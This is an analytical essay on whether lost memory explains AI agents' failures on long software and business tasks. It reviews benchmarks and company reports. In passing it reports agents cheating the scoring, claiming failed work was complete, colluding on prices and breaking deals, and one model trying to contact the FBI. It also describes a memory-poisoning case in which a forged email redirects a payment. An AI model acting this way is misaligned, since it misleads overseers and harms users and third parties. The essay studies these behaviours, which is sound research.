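An agent on a long project inherits its own earlier work along with its notes. If the billing agent converts six tables badly on Monday, a perfect summary won't fix them, and anything it builds on them later may be wrong too. Agents score poorly on several recent tests that let work accumulate this way, but forgetting is only one possible reason.

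### Building on one's own code

A task can be based on a long project history even if the agent's own work doesn't accumulate. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), the agent gets a codebase and the release notes for a later version, and has to make all the changes in one go. The next task starts from a clean codebase, so mistakes don't carry over.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent's code instead. It reconstructed 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects, with 9 to 23 per project. A milestone is a coherent piece of development, such as moving to a new version of a database library. The agent works through a project in one session. Each time it submits a milestone, the testing software copies its code for scoring and releases any milestones that depended on that one.

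The score for each milestone combines two measures. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent's code passes. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that passed before:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is closer to the lower of the two. Suppose an agent gets 8 of 10 required tests to pass but breaks 27 others. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 9/36, or 25%, and its score is 38%.

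When each milestone started from correct code, leading models scored over 80%. When each milestone built on the agent's own earlier work, the best score was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of milestones. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding features at an almost steady rate, but broken tests piled up and the faults carried over into later milestones.

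These sessions could span several context windows. Claude Code, for example, had a 200,000-token window and compacted the history at about 160,000 tokens. In one session that Deng and colleagues examined closely, the agent read and searched more after each major compaction, as if relearning the code. But agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns for milestones in the middle of a project than for the same milestones done separately, which Deng and colleagues attribute to what the agents had already learned about the code.

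The drop from 80% to 38% can't show how much harm forgetting did, because the agents that worked on separate milestones also had correct code to build on. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects using 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains are three bugs long. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tried to fix the bugs in order under three conditions. The table shows the average success rates for the three-bug chains.

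| What the agent started from | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' earlier fixes and a new conversation | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Its own earlier fixes and a new conversation | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Its own earlier fixes and the same conversation | 55% | 35% | 23% |

By the third bug, working on its own earlier fixes had lowered the average agent's success rate by 43 percentage points, while losing the conversation had lowered it by about one. GPT-5.5 was the only model that clearly benefited from keeping the conversation, which raised its success rate across all bugs from 42.2% to 46.8%.

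This is some of the best evidence that long projects can go wrong without any forgetting, but every bug came with a full description, so the agent never needed a fact that only the conversation contained. Some of the later failures may also be unfair to the agents, because a developer's original fix sometimes changed more than the bug report mentioned, and later tests could depend on those extra changes. An agent that fixed exactly what the report described would then fail a later bug. Jin and colleagues think that only a small portion of the failures came from requirements nobody could have inferred, but they don't give a count.

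The newest models still have trouble building on their own code. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models in November on 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps and a limit of two to four hours per step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it through four later versions. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the nine, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks.

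Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. One explanation is that failed steps leave bad code for the next step. Another is that some tasks are harder than others, so failures cluster. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these explanations by starting each step from correct code.

The time limit rarely caused failures, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of it. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. Agents often stopped once their own tests passed, but if an agent had misread the specification, its tests contained the same mistake. Better notes would not have corrected the misreading, because they would have repeated it.

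### Long runs and full windows

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 very large tasks. One was to rewrite Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, in a different programming language. Experts estimated that the tasks would take a person 40 to 400 hours, and the agents had two to ten hours. None of the 13 combinations of model and harness succeeded in more than 30% of attempts. That result alone is weak evidence about memory, because an agent with a time horizon below 40 hours should fail most of these tasks anyway.

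An average run used 27.2 million tokens. The harness resends the earlier text at every step, so this total counts the same text many times. Sending a 100,000-token prompt 272 times, for example, would reach the same total without ever filling a million-token window. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens themselves.

Some runs did outgrow their context windows. In Terminus 2, an open-source harness, none of the 71 runs that used a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the runs that didn't use one. This difference is unlikely to be chance alone, since 71 failures out of 71 would happen only about once in 750 times if the two groups were alike and summaries made no difference. But the groups probably differed, because a run that is going badly tends to last longer and so is more likely to need a summary.

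Desai and colleagues sorted 526 failures into five categories. Faulty code accounted for 41.6%, running out of time for 31.4% and attempts to cheat the scoring for 15.4%. The rest involved stopping too soon or checking the work poorly. No category covers lost information, which could have contributed to failures in any of them. Terminus 2 shows hints of it, since 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call and one run contained the same call 877 times in a row. But an agent that can still see the earlier result might also repeat a call because it is stuck.

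*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep a simulated vending machine business going over a long run. Anthropic, which later had a Claude model run a real shop, says the test grew out of the need to measure whether models can work for days or weeks without human help. The agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock.

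The agent's context held only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so older text kept dropping out. It could save notes in a scratchpad, a table of named values and a searchable store. Every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. In other runs, the same model wrote a long summary every day but never read one back.

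The failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson suggest that memory limits did not cause them. The timing is weak evidence for this, because a forgotten order may do no harm until the vending machine runs out of drinks, long after the order has left the context window.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it longer and harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and the headline score is the average of five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that context is limited to 69,000 tokens, with older text trimmed automatically. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that runs vary even with the same agent, because a language model writes the suppliers' replies.

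In a competitive version of the test, each agent runs its own vending machine. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, after a simulated year competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The best model in the 2025 test averaged a net worth of $2,218, but the rules have changed too much to compare the results directly.

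| Test | What carries forward | Crosses a context window? | Starts a new session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO | Nothing between tasks | Not by design | No |
| SWE-Milestone | Code and conversation | Yes, when the harness compacts | No |
| ChainSWE | Code, with or without the conversation | In set-ups that summarize after 50,000 tokens | Yes, in the conditions with new conversations |
| Multi-step SWE | Code and, in most tasks, a handoff note | Not specified | Not specified |
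| SWE-Marathon | Everything within one task | In some runs | No |
| Vending-Bench, both versions | The business and saved notes | Yes, as old text drops out | No |

Only ChainSWE compares starting a new session with continuing the old one, and its chains are short. None of these tests produces a time horizon.

### Designing a horizon across sessions

To measure a horizon across sessions, testers would need to run the same tasks with and without boundaries. Chang and colleagues used matched sessions of this kind in Switch-SWE, and PAST-Bench compared agents with their memory on and off. A cross-session test would combine the two designs. The success rates in this table are invented:

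| Version of the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No boundaries | 60% |
| Four boundaries, with saved memory | 50% |
| Four boundaries, without saved memory | 35% |

In this example, an agent without memory loses 25 percentage points at the boundaries between context windows. Memory recovers 15 of those points, but the agent still loses the other 10 by stopping and returning.

The model, harness and total budget would have to be the same in every version. The budget should include the tokens the agent uses to write and reread notes. If the budget reset with each new session, an interrupted agent might do better simply because it had more tokens to use.

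Some of the boundaries should come without warning, because an agent that knows it is about to stop can prepare a careful note. The tasks should also include facts that the files don't contain, like the billing project's rule about invoice numbers. Otherwise, a coding agent might recover nearly everything from the code, and the test would underestimate how much agents lose at boundaries in other kinds of work.

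Tasks that don't fit in one context window are harder to test because they can't be run without context boundaries as a baseline. Testers could instead compare runs of the same task with, say, two, four and eight boundaries.

They could then fit METR's curve separately to each version, with the odds of success on a task of length t given by (h/t)^β. Suppose longer tasks have more boundaries, as they do in real work. If the boundaries make every task as hard as one three times as long, the 50% horizon h falls to a third and the steepness β stays the same. If they increase the difficulty of longer tasks by a larger factor, the curve also gets steeper. Comparing the curves would show whether the penalty for lost context grows with project length.

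Such a test would need many runs. If success rates are near 50%, 200 runs of each version give a standard error of about 5 percentage points on the difference between two versions, which is just small enough to detect a 10-point loss. Testing three versions would take 600 runs per model, or $60,000 at an assumed $100 a run. Desai and colleagues report that single runs of SWE-Marathon can cost hundreds of dollars.

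### Timing people who stop and return

Human times would be harder to get than agent runs. Nobody can work for 100 hours without sleeping, so any human baseline for a task that long will include breaks, after which people have to work out where they were. Testers should count the time people spend rereading their notes, since an agent's rereading uses up its budget too.

Suppose three people each take 100 hours to complete a task and earn $100 an hour. Paying them costs $30,000, and doing the same for twenty such tasks costs $600,000. The real cost would be higher, because some people would fail or quit and METR's task lengths use only successful attempts.

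Measuring how much people lose from an interruption would take a second group, because nobody can be new to the same task twice. One group might work on consecutive days while the other took a week off in the middle. That would double the cost to $1.2 million. The study would also be hard to run, because a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks even without a break, and testers can't stop people from thinking about it in the evening.

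Researchers therefore tend to use cheaper substitutes. The times in SWE-Marathon are expert estimates, as were most of the times for the longest tasks in METR's January set. The human baseline for the original Vending-Bench was one person playing for five hours. These figures give a rough idea of how hard a task is, but they can't show how well a person resumes it after a week away.

### If every boundary took the same share

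Without such measurements, a simple model gives some idea of how losses could build up. Let p₀ be the chance of success without boundaries, k the number of boundaries and r the fraction of that chance that remains after each one. The chance of success is then

p = p₀ × rᵏ

The table shows what percentage of the original success rate remains.

| Fraction kept at each boundary | After 1 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
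|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If r is the share of successes an agent keeps at each boundary, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time without boundaries would succeed 42% of the time after ten boundaries with an r of 0.95, but less than 8% of the time with an r of 0.80. Small errors in r therefore change the predicted success rate a lot. In Switch-SWE, agents lost about a quarter of their successes over a typical three returns to the main task, which implies an r of about 0.91. At that rate, they would keep only 38% of their successes after ten returns. This extrapolation assumes that every return does the same damage and that the damage is permanent.

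A failure at one step often isn't permanent. In one Multi-step SWE task, agents wrote a tool for Ethereum, a blockchain, and updated it through 14 versions of the network's rules. Only 3 of 36 runs passed the thirteenth step, but 6 passed the fourteenth, so at least three runs failed the thirteenth and then passed the fourteenth.

The steps in Multi-step SWE aren't the same as boundaries, but they show that losses can compound much less than they would if each step were independent. If Claude Opus 5.5 had passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would have solved about 1% of eight-step tasks. Its success rate across all tasks was 18.5%. Its successes were concentrated in certain runs, partly because some tasks are easier and perhaps also because good code makes the next step easier.

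A model that allows for recovery fits better. Let s be the share of steps that agents pass once that share has stopped changing. Using the success rates after passed and failed steps,

s = 0.702s + 0.141(1 − s)

which gives s = 0.32. So the share of passed steps should level off at about a third instead of shrinking towards zero. In the last fifth of the tasks, it was 27.8%. The share of runs that had passed every step up to that point was only 9.0%. Multiplication is therefore more realistic when one loss is final, such as paying an invoice twice, than when the agent can go back and repair the work.

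Losses nearly multiplied in ChainSWE, though they came from faulty code rather than boundaries. Agents working on their own earlier fixes kept 56% of their normal success on the second bug and 34% on the third, close to the 31% expected if the same proportional loss had occurred twice. A boundary can also help, for example by clearing a history that had led the agent off course, and r would then be greater than one.

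### What safety tests in one session can miss

Accumulated work also affects safety. Ding and colleagues point out that most safety testing assumes an agent starts fresh. The agent counts as well behaved if its prompt contains nothing harmful and it takes only authorized actions. That reasoning fails once something saved in an earlier session can influence the agent's actions.

Suppose the billing agent reads a forged email on Monday with new bank details for a supplier and saves them to memory. On Thursday, in a new session, a user asks it to pay that supplier. The request is genuine and the agent has permission to make payments, but the money goes to a thief. Tests of either session alone could easily miss the problem, because the agent only saved a note on Monday and followed an ordinary instruction on Thursday.

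Memory can cause harm without an attacker. Ding and colleagues describe saved login details that still work after the user meant the access to end, and private information that reaches another user because nothing limits where the agent can use it. An agent can also make a habit of a procedure that worked once and use it where it is unsafe.

The competitive version of Vending-Bench is a published, safety-relevant test with lasting state. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times. A test that ended after the first emails would have caught the attempt to fix prices but not the broken agreement. The competition had no version without saved notes, so it doesn't show whether the notes contributed to either behavior.

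A more direct safety test would run the later session twice, once with the memory from the earlier session and once with a clean memory. If the agent pays the thief only in the first case, the saved note probably caused the payment. But testers can't try every possible memory, because just 20 notes that may each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

Ding and colleagues therefore propose rules that should hold whatever the memory contains. For example, saved information shouldn't gain authority or spread to new uses over time, and deleting a record should also delete what the agent derived from it. Testers also need to be able to trace a saved item to its source and undo its effects. Ding and colleagues built a small pilot test that scores an agent's answers and how it changes and repairs its saved state. The pilot found that current memory software doesn't expose some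 of the information needed for these checks. In the billing example, investigators might see the wrong bank details in the agent's memory but be unable to trace them to Monday's email.

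## How much of the failure on long work is due to memory

If the agent in the billing project never forgot anything, it could still archive the closed accounts when the company wanted to keep them, misunderstand the database, mistype a command, or spend its last hours repairing an approach it should have dropped. To judge how much memory contributes to failure on long work, we have to ask which failures would remain if the agent forgot nothing.

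### What perfect memory would leave unfixed

There are several possible explanations for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. They predict different results for an agent that could always see an accurate record of what it had done and been told.

| Why longer tasks may be harder | What perfect memory would change |
|---|---|
| The agent loses information along the way | Success would fall much less with length |
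| Long tasks are less clearly defined and require more judgment | Little, unless the judgment depended on something said earlier |
| Long tasks require more specialized knowledge | Little on a first project, more on later ones |
| More steps mean more chances for a random slip | Only slips caused by forgetting would disappear |
| The agent's own earlier mistakes lead it to make more | Results could get worse, because the mistakes would stay in view |
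| Long tasks require the agent to budget its time and effort | Some improvement, since it would know what it had already tried |

The judgment explanation fits METR's latest results on open-ended work. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and an agent can design a useless test without forgetting anything. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

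Judgment probably explains less of the decline on METR's original tasks. According to Second Thoughts, METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" from 0 to 16 and found fairly consistent results across the levels. But the tasks averaged only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. So judgment could still matter a great deal in real work.

GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt. Missing knowledge or skill explains this better than random slips do. Models are unlikely to lack general technical knowledge, since their training covers a lot about the fields METR tests, but it doesn't cover a particular company's billing system.

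The evidence is mixed on whether removing earlier mistakes from an agent's context helps. In the simulated investment fund, agents copied their own past behaviour, and removing it from the context would have helped. In ChainSWE, agents did no better on the third bug when they started a new conversation, because the faulty code was still there.

Poor budgeting is harder to separate from other causes of failure. Many agents in SWE-Marathon ran out of time, but that can happen because an agent misjudged the work, forgot what it had tried or lacked the skill to finish sooner. A harness can display a clock, but the agent still has to recognize when an approach isn't working.

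Too little training on long tasks may cause several of these problems. Short tasks are easier to create, and a developer can run more of them with the same computing power, so models have probably had less practice at long ones, including at managing their own context. The gains from CompactionRL suggest that some memory failures come from skills developers haven't yet trained, rather than from a fixed limit of language models.

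### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest version of the random-slip explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and can't recover from a failure. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt) = (1/2)^(t/T)

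where λ is the rate of failure and T is the half-life, which is the same as the 50% time horizon. This works like radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of eight hours completes half of all eight-hour tasks, a quarter of 16-hour tasks and an eighth of 24-hour tasks.

The next table compares this with the imaginary agent used earlier to explain METR's curve, which also had an eight-hour horizon.

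| Human time for the task | Constant chance of failure | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 39% |
| 64 hours | 0.4% | 20% |

Ord's model predicts higher success rates on short tasks and much lower ones on long tasks. In both models, though, requiring high reliability makes the horizon much shorter. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, or seven minutes for this agent. *Where's my ten minute AGI* similarly estimates that requiring reliability can shorten a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

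The model can also be used to calculate how far better memory would lengthen the horizon. Suppose λ is the sum of two rates, one for failures caused by lost information and one for all other failures. If lost information accounts for a quarter of λ, perfect memory lengthens the horizon by a third. If it accounts for half, perfect memory doubles the horizon, and METR's horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. A tenfold increase would require lost information to account for 90% of λ.

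These figures assume that information gets lost at a steady rate. If forgetting becomes more frequent as a project goes on, success should fall faster than Ord's formula predicts. But so far, when researchers have let the failure rate vary with task length, they have found that it falls as the task goes on.

That doesn't rule out growing memory losses, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide a risk of failure that rises during each task. If half of a set of tasks are easy for an agent at any length and the other half are impossible, it will succeed on 50% of both short and long tasks. The rate of failure will seem to drop to zero after the first few minutes, because only the easy tasks are left.

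### How OpenAI counts success

Companies that build AI systems have begun to publish how often agents complete their researchers' tasks. OpenAI's September report covered January to July. An AI agent classified the researchers' sessions, estimating how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent working on it had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, and its graph of success rates omitted points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

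Success rates generally rose over the period, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. An agent could therefore count as successful in that report without having done the work alone.

According to estimates in OpenAI's November update, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

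Ord's simplest model assumes that every hour of a task carries the same risk of failure, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. A 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would then mean about 21% on the longer ones, well below OpenAI's estimate of 35%. For March, the model would have predicted 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. The model therefore underestimates success on this work, and there is no sign that the risk per hour rises on longer tasks, at least up to eight hours.

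OpenAI's tasks weren't a random sample, though. The company warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Researchers who learn which jobs agents can do might stop giving them hopeless ones, which would raise the success rate, or start giving them harder ones, which would lower it. High-level planning remains a tiny part of what agents produce, so the success rates also provide little evidence about the decisions researchers keep for themselves.

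The classification could also err in either direction. Excluding uncertain outcomes probably removes a disproportionate number of open-ended tasks, which are harder for agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Large differences between kinds of work

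The rates vary widely with the agent's task. The table below combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting training runs | 35% |
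| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

If lost information were the main problem, agents should do best where the environment preserves most of the task state. The first row fits this, since the logs of a training run record what has happened so far. But agents did worst on coding, in the last row, even though a coding agent can usually recover much of its progress from the files.

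The tasks differ in other ways. Monitoring jobs may be shorter on average, and it is easier to tell whether a training run has crashed than whether new code will work well under heavy use. The code for running models may also depend on things that long-serving engineers know and nobody has written down. In that case the agent lacks knowledge that an employee would have built up over months, rather than having forgotten it.

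A "memory" failure can mean that an agent lost something it knew earlier, or that it never learned what a person in the same job would have learned. The distinction matters because better summaries can prevent the first problem, but the second calls for some way to accumulate experience.

OpenAI's record of human interventions could help separate these causes. A researcher who repeats an instruction from the day before is replacing information the agent lost. One who explains an unwritten rule is supplying local knowledge, and one who chooses between two experiments is supplying judgment. The September report counts interventions but doesn't sort them this way.

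### Google DeepMind's figures

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts of it were becoming automated while people stayed involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another iXBT article, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of proposed code changes that people handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and about 88% of changes still needed human editing. Argon solved about half the tasks in an internal test. Google's report drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. People remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

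The 11.9% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's figure is a success rate among tasks that researchers gave to agents, while Google DeepMind's is a share of all proposed changes, including those nobody tried to hand over completely. A company could have highly reliable agents and still have a low share of fully delegated changes if its engineers prefer to stay involved.

Choosing directions and designing experiments depend mainly on judgment. Diagnosing a training problem may depend more on memory, because it helps to have seen a similar problem last year. The survey didn't separate judgment from memory.

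### Are benchmark horizons misleading?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons based on benchmarks would be 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours.

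Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. But he predicted his benchmark figures from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A prediction five points too high would double the apparent gap. The last model on the METR chart he reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon of four hours, 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

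His other claim is that real horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark ones. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Suppose tasks in the two-to-four-hour range take 2.8 hours and those in the four-to-eight-hour range take 5.7 hours, which are the geometric midpoints. METR's formula then gives these horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
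| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but this estimate is much less certain because it comes from extending a curve through two points to tasks far shorter than those at either point. Its match with Naam's figure is partly luck.

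The two horizons grew so differently because the agents improved more on the longer tasks. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold in the shorter range and 3.6-fold in the longer one, which made the curve flatter. Slow growth at 80% is therefore compatible with rapid progress on long work. The slow growth could mean that a fairly constant share of tasks of every length fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. If lost context had increasingly held agents back on longer work, they should have improved less on the longer tasks.

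That is evidence against memory as the main obstacle, but only for tasks of up to eight hours, many of which probably fit in one session.

### Dividing up the gap

Much of the gap between benchmarks and real work may arise because the two scales measure task length using different people's time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time of a researcher who knew the project, adjusting for this difference alone would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. All other causes, including judgment, lost information and stricter standards, would together account for the remaining gap.

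At the 50% level, unfamiliarity with the project may explain the whole gap. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures, and a factor of 12 is within the range of how much longer newcomers take. But OpenAI's September description mentions only the time "a human would take", without specifying whether that person knows the project. If the classifier's estimates also assumed a newcomer, the whole gap would need another explanation.

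We can't tell from these data how much of the gap is due to memory, because other things change along with it. A task at OpenAI differs from a METR task in how clearly it is described, how much judgment it takes and which tools the agent has, as well as in how much an employee would already know. Naam's adjustment accounts for some ambiguity and tool faults, but nobody gave the same agents the same tasks with and without the project's history.

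METR's investigation of Anthropic, which came out before Naam's post, complicates the post's picture of slow progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

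Naam responds that higher spending may explain much of it, citing an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. Naam also objects that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence. Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher who directs a dozen agents on short jobs may work much faster even if none of them can run a project alone. The speed-up would then show that agents are useful, but not that they can sustain a goal for weeks.

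### Does an agent need to learn on the job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the missing ability is learning from experience. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After a mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough, because people learn to play by practising and correcting themselves.

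Patel doubted that summaries could fill the gap. He said Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together earlier, because compaction had removed the reason for it. In December 2025, he expected companies to make some progress on lasting learning within a year but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten.

Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar view in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They divide human intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall but zero for storing long-term memories. They regard very large context windows as a workaround that becomes inefficient when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience, and suggest that a model might instead need a part whose weights keep changing.

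Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He thought learning on the job might turn out not to be a barrier, because models start with far broader knowledge than any new employee and a million tokens of context is as much as a person could read in days or weeks.

PAST-Bench gives some support to Patel's saxophone comparison, since saved memory helped its agents about three times as much with facts as with procedures. People can write down a customer's address more easily than a skill. But software agents, unlike saxophone students, can save a procedure as a program. The agents that rewrote their program after the controls changed in a puzzle game kept a skill this way, without any change to their weights.

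OpenAI's researchers also provide evidence that an agent can be very valuable without learning on the job. In an internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, even though the engineer could learn the project, remember last month's failures and improve with practice. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

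These were hypothetical choices by people at a company that makes such agents. The researchers also remember much of the earlier work for the agent. They know why an experiment failed months ago and can put that in the prompt, so the team learns even when the agent doesn't. OpenAI describes its current system as a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern can manage without much memory of last year's work because a supervisor remembers it.

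Better models can also make up for a lack of experience. If horizons keep growing at METR's rate, it would take 8 to 15 months for new models to make up for a gap as large as the one between its newcomers and maintainers. If a project lasts only a few weeks, learning it would still be faster than waiting for a new model. For a job that lasts years, an employer could get much of the same benefit by waiting, though a new model that also knew the project would be better still.

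By late 2026, it therefore looks wrong to say that agents can't do substantial work without lasting changes to their weights. Whether notes and long contexts can replace everything an employee learns is less certain. A direct test would be to give an agent and a new employee the same ten projects in one company, one after another, and let both keep whatever notes they liked. If Patel is right, the employee should improve much more than the agent between the first project and the tenth, whereas if Amodei is right, the agent should keep up without any change to its weights.
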